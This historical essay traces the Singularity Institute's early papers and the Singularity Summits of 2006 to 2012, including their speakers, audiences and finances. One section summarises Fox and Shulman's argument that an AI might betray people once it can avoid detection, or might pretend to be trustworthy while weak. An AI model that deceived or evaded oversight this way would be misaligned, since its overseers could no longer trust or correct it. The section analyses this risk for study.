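An early intelligence explosion should thus begin fairly gradually, and a late one abruptly. Sandberg thought it was hard to argue consistently for one that was both late and gradual. If good AI software is a long way off, then, people would have less warning, which weakens the case for considering the subject unimportant on those grounds.

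Sandberg thought a sudden breakthrough would catch most societies unprepared. There would be little time to make the AIs docile, and the first to succeed would gain so much that developers would be tempted to neglect safety. He considered several remedies. One was to slow the improvement of computer chips, but he doubted that anyone would want to. Another was to work harder on brain emulation, which means copying a human brain into a computer in enough detail that the copy runs. Emulation might arrive earlier, while hardware was still scarce, but gaps in neuroscience could also delay it and leave the same overhang.

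The argument assumes that 10,000 people cannot do in one year what 1,000 do in ten, but if so, a thousand copies of an AI may not make discoveries a thousand times faster than one. The explosion would be sudden only if the AI could also think faster, and extra chips speed up a program only when its work can be divided among them. Salamon (2011), restating the case, put this kind of speed first among the reasons to expect a rapid transition. But experiments would still take time. The philosopher David Thorstad later raised a related objection, according to an online *Summary* of his paper *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*. He argued that a process can go no faster than its slowest part, so a single bottleneck could stop an intelligence explosion.

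The hardware side of the argument looks doubtful for another reason. Shulman and Sandberg assumed that an early AI would use all its makers' computers just to run. But today's large models take far more computing power to train than to run, so a company that has just trained one can use the same machines to run many copies. An early AI may therefore have an overhang too.

Sandberg described the argument as "pretty general" and "maybe not too deep". He promised a full paper, but MIRI's list contains only the eight-page version in the proceedings. In Sandberg, the Institute had a co-author with a post at Oxford, and the Future of Humanity Institute listed the talk among its own activities in *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2015).

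### Why intelligence might not bring kindness

Joshua Fox, an associate of the Institute, also spoke in Munich. His paper with Shulman, *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence* (Fox and Shulman, 2010), was a reply to people who expect a very intelligent machine to be good to humans without any special effort by its designers. That expectation has some basis in ordinary life, where thoughtful people often see that cruelty does not benefit them. Fox and Shulman examined three ways in which greater intelligence might lead to kinder behaviour.

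The simplest is self-interest. A selfish person may treat others well because they can reward, punish or avoid him. According to the summary of Fox's talk in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (Cannon 2010), this depends on others being able to watch what the agent does and respond to it, and people may be unable to do either with a superintelligence.

In an invented example, an AI would gain 100 by betraying people undetected and lose 1,000 if they caught it. With a 50 per cent chance of being caught, it would lose 450 on average by betraying them, so it cooperates. If it becomes clever enough to reduce that chance to 1 per cent, it would gain 89 on average, so it no longer has a reason to cooperate, even though its goals are the same.

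An AI might also adopt a lasting disposition to be kind. While it is still weak, it has a good reason to make itself permanently trustworthy, because people will then be more willing to help it, much as they are with a person who has a good reputation. But the AI benefits only if people believe it has changed, and unless they can inspect and understand its program, pretending works just as well. The disposition also has to persist after the AI no longer needs anyone's help.

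The last possibility is that an AI would come to care about people for their own sake, perhaps because it had thought harder about morality. Fox and Shulman did not think this would happen by itself, because an AI would protect the goals it already had, for the reason Yudkowsky and Omohundro had given. An AI that wanted only to win at chess could understand human morality perfectly and use that knowledge just to predict its opponents.

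Some philosophers would reject this last step. They believe that there are objective moral facts, and that nobody can truly recognise one without feeling some pull to act on it. If they are right, a superintelligence might well discover morality and follow it. Dung rejects this objection in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* and thinks that AI built with something like today's methods would probably keep bad goals once it had them. The dispute depends on whether a moral belief can motivate an agent by itself, which philosophers have argued about for centuries.

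Fox and Shulman's argument supports the modest claim in their title, that intelligence does not guarantee kindness. For that, they needed only one plausible kind of machine that is intelligent and unkind, and they did not show that most intelligent machines would be like that. Goertzel, who was writing his criticism of the Institute in the same month, mainly wanted to know how likely disaster was.

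Philosophers know a closely related idea from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), published two years later in *Minds and Machines*. His "orthogonality thesis" is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The article gave the idea a memorable name and appeared in a journal where philosophers look for such arguments.

### An argument about what counts as a publication

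In August 2010, in the comments on a LessWrong post about self-doubt, a reader complained that the Institute seemed to have no public ties to mainstream institutions with relevant expertise. A supporter replied that the Institute ran LessWrong jointly with the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, that its researchers had published academic papers, and that the Singularity Summit's website listed partners including Google and *Scientific American*. The supporter thought that it could perhaps have done better, but that accusing the Institute of not trying was wrong.

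Another commenter answered that most of the items were not academic publications in the usual sense but research reports, which a reputable journal still had to accept. The commenter said that a journal provides some unbiased review, a place for other people to publish criticism, a promise to keep the article available, and an entry in the indexes that scholars search, and suggested that perhaps the Future of Humanity Institute should start one. Someone else replied that suitable journals already existed, such as *Minds and Machines*, and that people at the Institute were preparing their current papers for submission.

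The first reader then admitted to having exaggerated, but still thought the engagement did not amount to much.

The critic was largely right about the papers. The Munich conference was still two months away, and the two Barcelona papers had been talks without published proceedings, so the Institute's only printed conference work was six pages in Tokyo. "Research report" was the wrong name for those pages, because outsiders had selected them, though only from summaries. Yudkowsky's chapters for Springer and Oxford would have been better evidence for the supporter to use. The Summit's partners were weak evidence, because supporting a public event does not involve judging anyone's research.

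But the Institute was trying, as the supporter said, and the authors learned to publish in journals. According to MIRI's list, none of the nine papers appeared in a journal under its original title, but several authors wrote about the same subjects again with academic partners. Fox wrote about safety engineering for AI with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy in the philosophy journal *Topoi* in 2013. Shulman wrote about arms races with Armstrong and Bostrom in "Racing to the Precipice", which the Future of Humanity Institute issued as a report before *AI & Society* published it in 2015. In their model, rival teams neglect safety to finish first.

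Interest in the original papers came mostly from people who already knew the Institute. Cannon heard of Fox's talk through Michael Anissimov, who had co-written one of the Barcelona papers. *Which consequentialism?* is the subject of *Moral divergence*, an encyclopedia entry on LessWrong, the community's own site. Sotala and Yampolskiy cited several of the papers in their 2014 survey for *Physica Scripta*, but Sotala had written one of the Munich papers.

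## The first Singularity Summit, at Stanford in 2006

On 13 May 2006, Yudkowsky spoke at the first Singularity Summit, a free public conference in Stanford University's Memorial Auditorium. The event let the Institute put him in front of a university audience four years before the Munich papers, and before Springer or Oxford had published any of his chapters.

The main attraction was Ray Kurzweil, an inventor whose best-selling book *The Singularity Is Near* had come out the year before. In the 13 April press release, which Yudkowsky forwarded to mailing lists, Kurzweil predicted that by 2029 computers would pass the Turing test, in which a machine must convince people in conversation that it is human. He expected civilisation to be "billions of times more intelligent" by the 2040s. Tyler Emerson, the Institute's director, and Peter Thiel, its new patron, moderated the summit.

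### The programme

The organisers announced a question for each of nine speakers, given here in shortened form.

| Speaker | Known as | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil | Inventor and author | Will the change be gradual or rapid, and how will people stay in control? |
| Douglas Hofstadter | Cognitive scientist, author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach* | How likely is a network of superminds to eclipse or absorb people within a few decades? |
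| Sebastian Thrun | Director of Stanford's AI laboratory | How does AI compare with human skills after the recent race for driverless cars? |
| Nick Bostrom | Oxford philosopher | Will superintelligence help to reduce threats to human survival? |
| K. Eric Drexler | Nanotechnology pioneer | Will nanotechnology help to build better nanotechnology, so that change accelerates? |
| Christine Peterson | Nanotechnology pioneer | How can humanity and the biosphere come safely through the Singularity? |
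| Cory Doctorow | Science fiction novelist | Will technology serve people or control them? |
| Max More | Futurist | Will people's emotional and ethical intelligence keep up with their other abilities? |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Research fellow at the Institute | How can people shape the intelligence explosion for humanity's benefit? |

Only Hofstadter's question was about how likely the whole scenario was. The environmentalist Bill McKibben and the futurist John Smart had no question in the release, but the *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links* includes talks by both. The venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson was also on the programme. Peterson, announcing the event on the Foresight Institute's site, expected him and Thiel to moderate a panel, but the list of talks has no panel for that year.

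### Whose event it was

According to the release, Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program, which teaches undergraduates and master's students about the relationship between people and computers, hosted the summit. The Institute was one of six co-sponsors, listed between a San Francisco design studio and a student club that two freshmen had founded in 2004. The other three were the hedge fund Clarium Capital, which Thiel ran; the website KurzweilAI.net, which Kurzweil had founded; and the biotechnology company United Therapeutics.

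Emerson wanted people to see the Summit as a Stanford event. In early April, *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, a post on the life-extension blog Fight Aging!, called the Institute the "principal driving force" behind the Summit. Emerson wrote to the blogger that this was "partially accurate", but that "this isn't an SIAI event". He explained that Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program had organised it and the Institute was co-sponsoring it.

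The practical arrangements suggest that the blogger was mostly right. Emerson was the first press contact on the release, which gave his telephone number for further information, and he also sent out publicity. He, Thiel and Todd Davies, the programme's associate director, opened the day. Several speakers already had ties to the Institute, including Drexler and Peterson, both of the Foresight Institute, and Bostrom, Yudkowsky's editor.

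Emerson had a good reason to play down his own organisation's part. Outsiders may conclude that scholars think a subject is worth discussing if a university programme holds a conference on it, but a small charity's conference shows them only that the charity cares about the subject. He may also have wanted to give the hosts due credit. In the comments under the post, he listed what the Institute needed before it could hire and fund gifted researchers: "knowledge, skills, contacts, awareness, legitimacy, and so on".

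Stanford's name on the event was not an endorsement. Davies noted in the release that some people wanted to hasten the Singularity, while others considered it unlikely or dangerous. He promised a public discussion among a range of thinkers.

As a co-sponsor, the Institute could still describe itself alongside a university department. It called itself a "research and public interest institute" that aimed to foster a community of researchers. But a sceptical commenter on Fight Aging! found pages on its website where it promised to "accelerate the arrival of the Singularity", which was hard to reconcile with Emerson's account of a group worried about disaster. Emerson admitted that some of the material was four or five years out of date and hoped to revise it after the Summit.

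Later accounts gave the Institute much more credit. In September 2007, the think tank IEET described the Institute as the host in its introduction to *Bostrom talk on X-Risk and AI transcribed* (2007). The organisation's later page, MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, names MIRI, Kurzweil and Thiel as the conference's founders and Stanford only as the place where it began. By then the series was a success, and having founded it gave the Institute more standing than having sponsored the Stanford event. Both descriptions can be true, since the Institute could have helped to start a series whose first event somebody else formally hosted. But the later page doesn't mention that a university programme had put its name to that event, or that the Institute had once insisted on it.

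### Famous company

Emerson publicised the Summit mainly through its best-known speakers. His notice for the popular blog Boing Boing, published in *Singularity conference at Stanford on May 13* (2006), lists Kurzweil, Hofstadter, Drexler, Bostrom and Doctorow, who himself wrote for the blog. Yudkowsky is not named and is included only in the phrase "many more".

This worked on at least one reader. In *The Singularity Summit*, the blogger nemorathwald (2006) called the line-up the most exciting ever and regretted that such people would probably not want to come to a science fiction convention. The blogger explained that the summit was different because "it's an academic conference", where specialists could work in peace without their fans. In fact, anyone could reserve a free seat, and the speakers included a novelist and a venture capitalist. The Stanford setting and a few professors were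 enough to make the event look more scholarly than it was.

The Summit also drew authority from people who were not on its programme. Its website had a section headed "What others have said", which featured Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, among others. nemorathwald wondered whether Minsky and some of the others would attend.

### The sceptics on stage

Hofstadter spoke second, straight after Kurzweil. He had already organised a conference at Stanford in April 2000, without the Institute's help, on whether "spiritual robots" would replace humanity by 2100. Kurzweil was among the participants, another of whom recalls the event in The Technium's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*

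At the Summit, Hofstadter used his own cartoons to attack Kurzweil's prediction that people would upload their minds to computers, according to *Short Attention Span Theater* (2006), a blog post from the next day. An attendee wrote in *Is the singularity near?* (2006) that Hofstadter's best point was that the subject needed much more rigorous discussion. The attendee saw little "science" in the ideas presented that day.

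Short Distance Ahead's *The Year Was 2006*, a newsletter essay written with the help of AI, quotes Hofstadter as saying he would be "very surprised" if anything like the Singularity happened in the next 100 to 200 years. According to the essay, he added that if it did, people might end up as zoo animals, die out, or live alongside the machines like ants. The essay gives no source for these remarks, and it presents Kurzweil's statement from the press release as something he told the audience, so the wording is uncertain. If the quotation is right, Hofstadter disagreed with Kurzweil about the date but shared some of the Institute's fears about the outcome. He has since said that recent progress in AI fills him with terror.

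The organisers arranged for McKibben, a critic of new technology, to speak from Maine through a system that displayed him life-size and in three dimensions. His talk, "Being good enough", made a different kind of objection. He argued along similar lines in a passage that appears in *@billmckibben vs the Cult of the Singularity* (2015), which discusses the geneticist Lee Silver's vision of immortal, superhuman descendants who spend their time on questions such as why there is something rather than nothing. McKibben found such questions dull compared with "how are you feeling" and "can I give you a hand with that".

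McKibben doubted that people should want what AI might give them, so a person could agree with him and still accept everything the Institute believed about AI's power. Yudkowsky had a partial answer in Coherent Extrapolated Volition, under which an AI would leave people much as they are if they would want that on reflection. McKibben might well have objected to having a machine work out what he would want.

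### Speakers who did not share the Institute's view

The Institute's differences with Kurzweil were easy to miss. Hibbard, Yudkowsky's old opponent, quoted a passage from *The Singularity Is Near* in which Kurzweil expects AI to be embedded in human bodies and brains, so that "it will reflect our values because it will be us". Yudkowsky did not think an AI would acquire human values so easily. A newcomer who left the Summit believing Kurzweil would therefore expect superintelligence but have little reason to support research on Friendly AI.

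Thrun had the strongest technical credentials of the day's speakers but barely discussed the summit's subject. His team had won a $2 million prize from the American military's research agency with Stanley, a car that drove itself over 132 miles of desert roads. Dick Lepre, who wrote about economics, described the talk on the political website Daily Kos. He reported that the teams received the course only two hours before the start, and that Thrun joked his team had loaded the map in 30 seconds and spent the rest of the time drinking beer. A year before Stanley's win, no car had completed even a tenth of the course. The win was impressive evidence of progress in AI, but it concerned one narrow skill.

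According to A Short Distance Ahead, even Thiel called himself a "quasi-convert" and did not know whether computers would surpass people at everything. He had noticed that chess lost its prestige once computers played it better than people. Lepre also remembered a speaker making this point, which supports that part of the newsletter's account.

Bostrom came closest to recommending the Institute's work. His subject was existential risk, meaning the risk of a disaster that would destroy intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically limit its future. He divided such disasters into four kinds:

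- In a "bang", humanity dies out suddenly.
- In a "crunch", it survives but can never develop into something better.
- In a "shriek", it develops, but achieves only a narrow part of what is possible and desirable.
- In a "whimper", an advanced civilisation gradually loses what made it valuable.

A badly programmed superintelligence was second on Bostrom's list of bangs, after nanotechnological weapons. He also gave estimates of the total risk from all causes. Martin Rees had put it at 50 per cent over a century, the philosopher John Leslie at 30 per cent over 500 years, and Bostrom at 25 per cent. He admitted the numbers were more or less "grabbed from a hat", and that people who believe the risk is high are more likely to write books about it. At the end, he put Friendly AI research on a list of "possible things to consider", along with watching for epidemics and mapping asteroids, but would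 not say these were the best options.

The recommendation was cautious, but it came from the director of an Oxford institute and presented the Singularity Institute's speciality as one sensible precaution among several. Yudkowsky's talk covered material similar to his draft chapter for Bostrom's book. According to Documenting the Coming Singularity's *The Explosion of Intelligence* (2007), he told the audience that their generation was responsible for shaping the intelligence explosion. If the list of talks follows the running order, he was the tenth of eleven speakers.

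Three days before the event, Hibbard (2006) complained in *The Singularity Summit and regulation of AI* that nobody on the programme seemed likely to argue for government regulation of intelligent machines. He hoped Bostrom might, but Bostrom called only for more research and for institutions to bring scholars and policy makers together. Hibbard suggested adding the Dalai Lama and James Hughes, a transhumanist who favoured regulation and who spoke at the next Summit.

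### How many people came

The best evidence of the audience's size is an online listing that michaelroyames (2006) posted on 10 April, which gives the seating as "limited to around 1800". A commenter on the listing reported that the organisers had offered seats to the first 200 people on the waiting list.

A Short Distance Ahead claims that "more than two thousand people" packed the auditorium, but the essay cites no count, and the figure exceeds the listed number of seats. It may come from the number of people who tried to reserve, or be an exaggeration. The audience was probably somewhat below 1,800, since some people who reserve free seats don't come. That is still remarkable for an event that such a small charity had helped to arrange. Curiosity about Kurzweil and Hofstadter, and the free entry, must explain much of the turnout. Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences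 Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, counted about 600 people at the following year's Summit in San Francisco.

### What the press and the bloggers noticed

The Institute got its best publicity from an article the *San Francisco Chronicle* published before the event. Yudkowsky is the first person quoted in the opening, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduced. He said that superintelligence could turn out very well, or "very, very bad if we get it wrong". The reporter introduced him as a research fellow at a nonprofit co-sponsoring the event. The conference had made him an expert whom a large newspaper could quote on the future of AI.

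Much of the other coverage came from people with some connection to the event. Doctorow's own blog carried a notice, Kurzweil's publicist wrote a series of posts, and a nanotechnology site blogged from the hall. The organisers put recordings of all the talks online, including Yudkowsky's.

Attendees who wrote about the Summit paid Yudkowsky less attention than the *Chronicle* had. Lepre named Kurzweil, Thrun, Drexler and Smart as speakers who had impressed him. *Is the singularity near?* praises Kurzweil, Hofstadter and Thrun, and reports that Drexler looked bored and did not return after lunch. Neither account mentions Yudkowsky, and both mention the Institute only in a list of links.

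The warnings annoyed Lepre. He was "stunned by the reactionary attitude" of many speakers and much of the audience, which he attributed to fear of technology. He thought the Singularity was worth attempting as long as the risk of disaster was "minuscule", though Bostrom had just told him that the few people who had studied the risks to humanity's survival considered them alarmingly high.

In *Seminal Singularity and AGI events*, LaBlogga (2006) compared the Summit with a workshop on artificial general intelligence held near Washington the following weekend. LaBlogga thought both were important, but found that the speakers on the Singularity had hardly worked together and did not share a vocabulary. LaBlogga suggested an organisation, perhaps like the Foresight Institute, to handle the movement's marketing, outreach and policy. The Singularity Institute, which had just helped to fill a Stanford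 auditorium for the Summit, had been trying to become such an organisation for two years.

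## The Singularity Summits of 2007 to 2012: programme, audience and money

The Summit returned in September 2007 as a two-day conference in San Francisco. The Institute was now the host, so it could choose the speakers and keep any income, but it no longer had Stanford's name on the event. It held a Summit every year through 2012. The dates below come from Timelines Wiki, and the speakers from a list of talks on MIRI's website.

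| Dates | City | Two of the speakers |
|---|---|---|
| 8–9 September 2007 | San Francisco | Rodney Brooks, roboticist, on the Singularity as a period, not an event; Peter Norvig of Google on technological change |
| 25 October 2008 | San Jose | Esther Dyson, investor, on personal genomics; Justin Rattner, Intel's technology chief, on computer chips |
| 3–4 October 2009 | New York | David Chalmers, philosopher, on simulation and the Singularity; Stephen Wolfram, software entrepreneur, in conversation |
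| 14–15 August 2010 | San Francisco | James Randi, magician and sceptic, on scientific consensus; Irene Pepperberg, psychologist, on nonhuman intelligence |
| 15–16 October 2011 | New York | Tyler Cowen, economist, on stagnation; Ken Jennings, quiz champion, on computers that "think" |
| 13–14 October 2012 | San Francisco | Steven Pinker, psychologist, on the history of violence; Carl Zimmer, science writer, on viruses |

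### Tickets and attendance

Seats at Stanford had been free, but three years later a weekend ticket for the New York Summit cost $498. In *Machine Intelligence*, a report for *Forbes*, Myers (2009) put the audience at more than 800, though some of them were probably guests or journalists who paid nothing. By the summer of 2012 a two-day ticket cost $635, according to MIRI's *August 2012 Newsletter* (2012), and the price was due to rise again on 15 August.

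Sources conflict over when people began to pay for the Summit. *SIAI—An Examination*, by a LessWrong reader, states that the Summit was free until 2008, when the Institute began charging for registration and accepting sponsors. But it also states that the Institute first reported income from its programmes in 2007, and it attributes such income to the Summit. The 2008 date comes from an online post about that year's event. The income figure is better evidence because it comes from a return the Institute had to file with the tax authorities, so the 2007 Summit very probably brought in some money. This may have come from sponsors, since the Summit had co-sponsors even in 2006, or from an admission charge that the reviewer did not know about.

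Attendance grew from about 600 in 2007 to more than 800 in 2009, and MIRI later gave "over 800" as the usual figure. The reviewer had heard that the 2010 Summit was the largest yet. This may be true only of the Summits that charged for admission, because the Stanford Summit was held in a hall with about 1,800 seats.

### What the Summit earned and what Thiel gave

The 2007 Summit cost $101,577, or about $170 per attendee. That year three donors gave the Institute a total of $323,000. Peter Thiel gave $125,000, more than the Summit cost, Robert Zahra gave $123,000, and Brian Cartmell gave $75,000.

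In 2009 a former contractor seriously harmed the Institute's fragile finances by stealing $118,803, more than the 2007 Summit had cost. Amy Willey, who had arrived as an intern that September, discovered the theft in November. She soon became chief operating officer and organised the last three Summits.

The Summit first made a surplus in 2010. In February 2011 the Institute's staff discussed its finances with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, and described the Summit as "(slightly) revenue-positive", according to notes he later published. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* summarises the annual tax returns, which show how the Summit's income compared with gifts.

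| Year | Gifts | Programme income | Sales of assets | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $756,002 | $158,891 | $0 | $644,669 |
| 2011 | $664,211 | $282,134 | $0 | $955,744 |
| 2012 | $1,006,055 | $295,086 | $332,324 | $1,314,099 |
| 2013 | $1,329,419 | $1,203 | $365,806 | $702,093 |

Programme income nearly disappeared in 2013, when the Institute no longer had the Summit, which suggests that most of the earlier money came from it. The 2012 figure of $295,086 may also include fees for workshops run by the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a training organisation that started inside the Institute and became independent around that time. Even if all of that money came from the Summit, it would equal only about 465 tickets at $635, so many of the 800 people in the audience must have paid less than that or nothing.

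In each of the last three Summit years, the Institute received two to five times as much in gifts as in programme income. Thiel was the most important donor. Staff told Karnofsky that Thiel had given $250,000 of the $500,000 to $700,000 they had received over the previous year. That contribution was larger than the Institute's gross programme income for 2010. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* also lists his foundation among the donors of at least $500,000.

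Thiel was also a regular speaker. He spoke on financial markets in 2007. At the 2009 Summit in New York, he spoke on macroeconomics and sat on two panels, and he returned in 2011. His support had begun before the first Summit, but the conference gave him a reason to stay involved and a public platform.

The reviewer concluded that the Summit's benefits were "effectively free", since tickets and sponsors covered its costs. This is true only if those costs include the time of the people who ran it. Willey earned about $50,000 a year, and the president and the media director also worked on the event. Total spending fell by $612,000 in 2013, about twice the programme income the Institute lost. Some of that drop must be due to CFAR's departure, so the returns are not enough to establish how much the Summit cost. They do show that it was never a major source of money for research.

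### The New York programme of 2009

The *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links* contains 31 items for the 2009 Summit: an introduction, three panels and 27 talks, if Wolfram's conversation is counted as a talk. The talks fall into the groups below, based mainly on their titles.

| Subject | Talks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| AI risk, or how to make AI beneficial | 3 | Anna Salamon on shaping the intelligence explosion; Ben Goertzel on beneficial AGI |
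| Great risks in general, and the value of studying them | 2 | Yudkowsky on cognitive biases and giant risks |
| Building or using AI | 5 | Marcus Hutter on intelligent agents; Brad Templeton on self-driving cars |
| Brains, minds and brain emulation | 6 | Anders Sandberg on copying a brain into a computer; Stuart Hameroff on consciousness |
| Technological and economic trends | 5 | Ray Kurzweil on exponential growth; Thiel on macroeconomics |
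| Science, expertise and other computing | 4 | Michael Nielsen on quantum computing; Robin Hanson on how society identifies experts |
| Ageing | 2 | Aubrey de Grey on defeating it; Gregory Benford on breeding for long life |

Chalmers's talk is the third in the first group, because he discussed how people might keep an advanced AI under control. Even counting the two talks on risk in general, only five of the 27 talks dealt with the problem that the Institute existed to solve. Chalmers gave one of the five, and people with positions at the Institute gave the other four, including two by Salamon.

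A person who attended both days would have heard more about the brain than about AI risk, though talk titles are an imperfect guide. A speaker such as Hutter may have mentioned dangers while explaining how to build an intelligent agent.

Two years earlier, in 2007, nearly every talk had been about AI. Yudkowsky gave two of them, one on the challenge of Friendly AI, and Steve Omohundro spoke about machines that improve themselves. By 2008 the Summit also covered personal genomics and the X Prizes, which reward inventors for feats such as private space flight. In 2012 Temple Grandin, an expert on animals who has written about her own autism, spoke about the different ways people think.

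The Institute had a commercial reason to choose this mixture. It had to sell several hundred tickets, and few people would have paid $498 to hear two days of argument about an AI's goals. Talks on robots and long life could attract people who would then hear Salamon or Yudkowsky as well. But these people might remember AI safety as one more futurist enthusiasm, no better supported than the others.

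The organisers did invite sceptics, as they had at Stanford. In 2008 the science journalist John Horgan debated the Singularity with Kurzweil. Two years later the biologist Dennis Bray spoke on what cells can do that robots cannot, and debated with the neuroscientist Terry Sejnowski whether anyone could soon emulate living systems realistically. In 2011 Cowen, who thought economic progress had slowed, debated with the Institute's president, Michael Vassar. In 2012 the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell spoke about the "barrier of meaning" that AI still had to cross. Inviting them helped the Institute's reputation for fairness, but they mostly questioned how fast technology would advance. Hardly any of their session titles refer to whether an advanced AI would be dangerous.

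### The audience in New York

Myers found people with money in the audience. At lunch on the first day, two hedge fund managers said they had flown in from London because the Singularity was vital to their long-term investments. Thiel's talk suited them. He argued that every loan is a claim on the future, because the lender expects the borrower to become rich enough to repay it, so a severe credit crisis means that people were wrong about future growth. He blamed the crisis on disappointing technology rather than the housing market.

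The audience preferred other speakers' talks to the Institute's. Kurzweil received wild applause, and Templeton's videos of robotic cars were another favourite. Templeton pointed out that human drivers killed 40,000 people a year in the United States and promised that robots would not drink and drive. An insurance agent asked what would then happen to collision insurance.

Yudkowsky had a cooler reception, at least on the panel described by a reporter for The New Atlantis, a journal often critical of transhumanism. Vassar asked Thiel, de Grey and Yudkowsky when they had realised they wanted to change the world. Yudkowsky replied that once he had seen there was a problem, "it never occurred to me not to save the world". The answer drew scattered laughter and applause. The reporter found him condescending and thought the audience seemed uncomfortable with him, even though nearly everyone there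 was on his side.

De Grey then argued for embarrassing people who defend ageing, so that they would see how wrong they were. Thiel thought this was a poor approach because people may have deep reasons for their beliefs, and said he preferred to explain his own views patiently. The reporter considered Thiel easily the most charming person on the stage.

This is one hostile observer's impression of one session, so it is weak evidence about the whole audience. But it fits Myers's account. Her article quotes Vassar's warning that people would be as powerless after the Singularity as jellyfish are today, and does not mention Yudkowsky.

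The programme included computer scientists, but Myers also asked one who had not attended, Ariel Rabkin, a doctoral student at Berkeley. He told her that nobody he worked with had ever mentioned the Singularity, and that AI comparable to people was very hard and nowhere near. One student cannot speak for a profession, but Berkeley had one of the world's best computer science departments and was close to the Institute's office. His colleagues' silence is also notable because three of the four Summits held by then had been in the Bay Area.

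### Publicity, donors and recruits

*SIAI—An Examination* made the fullest case for the Summit. It argued that some experts might want to work on AI risk but fear ridicule from colleagues, and that they may feel safer doing so if they see respected people discussing the subject in public and read about it in ordinary newspapers. It linked this to Yudkowsky's scale of "shock levels", which had given the SL4 mailing list its name. Yudkowsky had written that an idea one level beyond what people are used to makes them enthusiastic, but one four levels beyond "can get you burned at the stake". On this reasoning, a conference could make strange ideas familiar one level at a time.

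The Summit got the Institute's subject into the press. The reviewer listed articles in *Popular Science*, *Popular Mechanics*, the *Guardian* and *Time*, and claimed that recordings of the talks reached hundreds of thousands of people online. MIRI was especially proud of the *Time* article, which made the cover. Before the 2012 Summit the Institute prepared a press kit with an overview of its research and biographies of its staff and supporters, according to MIRI's *September 2012 Newsletter* (2012). Myers, however, was critical, and wrote of "cargo-cult enthusiasm" and of prophets predicting that the end was near.

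The Summit also helped Vassar to meet academics. In MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013), Muehlhauser thanked him for building relationships with Chalmers, the psychologist Gary Marcus and the physicist Max Tegmark, who had all spoken at Summits. Marcus had since written about AI safety for a wide readership, and Tegmark was preparing a book with a section on the Singularity. Their interest is better evidence of influence than audience size, because scholars who take up a subject can publish on it where the Institute could not. The Summit's best-known results were Chalmers's paper on the Singularity and the 2010 meeting between Thiel and the founders of the AI company DeepMind.

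There is less evidence that the Summit brought in donors and staff. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who became one of the Institute's largest donors, spoke at the Summit in 2011 and 2012, but he was already matching other people's gifts by the winter of 2010–11. According to the staff, he had spent several days looking around the Bay Area for a good rebuttal to the Institute's ideas and had not found one. His support seems to have depended more on those ideas than on the Summit.

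Yudkowsky's writing for the general public may have been a better way to find supporters. According to Timelines Wiki, at least four of the major donors of 2013 first came across the organisation through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, his novel published online in instalments. Many of the Institute's visiting fellows found it through LessWrong. Ethan Dickinson, a volunteer who transcribed talks from the 2012 Summit, also first became interested through the novel. Both the novel and LessWrong were free to read from anywhere.

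Muehlhauser also credited Vassar with building a community in New York starting in 2006, before any Summit took place there. Carl Shulman and Willey were among its early members. The Summits held there in 2009 and 2011 probably helped it grow.

### Famous speakers and few endorsements

Karnofsky was an outsider whom the Summit might have been expected to persuade. In June 2010 he wrote on GiveWell's blog that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject. He did not think the Institute was a strong choice for donors, but he planned to attend that year's Summit and encouraged others to consider going.

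He was still unconvinced when he interviewed the staff the following February. He told them that many impressive people had a loose connection with the Institute, such as having spoken at the Summit, but that few explicitly endorsed its mission or its ability to carry it out. The staff answered that Thiel and Tallinn did, which was true, but both men were donors and neither was an AI researcher.

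Karnofsky wanted an achievement that many people had attempted and few had managed, such as a patent, a successful product or an important publication. The staff agreed that an outsider could reasonably wait for one, and said they were trying to publish in academic journals. A conference full of celebrities had got his attention, but it was not evidence that the Institute's own people were good at research.

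He had identified the Summit's main weakness as a source of authority, which was that neither its speakers nor its partners had judged the Institute's research. Pinker, for example, could talk about violence in 2012 without having any opinion on Friendly AI.

### Confusion with Kurzweil

Kurzweil appeared at every Summit, and more than once at several of them. MIRI's list has no talk by Yudkowsky for 2008 or 2012, although Timelines Wiki lists him as a speaker in 2012. Someone who knew the Institute only through the Summits could easily have taken it for Kurzweil's organisation.

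In 2010 the technology news site Xconomy advertised the Summit as the work of an institute "founded in 2006 by Ray Kurzweil and Peter Thiel". It gave the year of the first Summit as the Institute's founding date and named the conference's two most famous backers instead of the Institute's three founders. The notice was a short listing, but thousands of people who would never read *Creating Friendly AI* could learn about the Institute from notices like it.

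Singularity University made the problem worse. Kurzweil had co-founded it and was its chancellor. From 2009 it taught students and business leaders about fast-moving technologies on a NASA site in California. It shared the word "Singularity" and some people with the Singularity Institute, but the two were otherwise unconnected.

Supporters of the Institute saw the effect on their own colleagues. In an online discussion of its reputation, one wrote that academics often confused it with Kurzweil's activities. They regarded Singularity University, which charged $25,000 for two months, as something of a scam, and assumed that the Singularity Institute was behind "all those crazy singularity things". Another supporter was embarrassed to mention the Institute's full name or the Summit. A third thought the word "Singularity" had become a dumping ground for every exciting prediction about the future.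 These are anecdotes, but they are more credible because they come from people who wanted the Institute to succeed and had no wish to exaggerate its difficulties.

The confusion mattered because the Institute did not share Kurzweil's confidence that AI would take on human values, and its argument did not depend on his forecasts of steady exponential progress. An AI that could redesign itself might be dangerous even if computer chips stopped improving on schedule. A scientist who rejected Kurzweil's graphs might therefore have dismissed the Institute for the wrong reason.

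Yudkowsky had tried to separate these ideas at the 2007 Summit, in a talk on three schools of thought about the Singularity: Kurzweil's accelerating change, the novelist Vernor Vinge's claim that nobody can predict what happens after machines overtake people, and I. J. Good's intelligence explosion. The distinction was useful, but the Summit's title used "Singularity" for all three, and the Institute put Kurzweil on the programme each year because he sold tickets.

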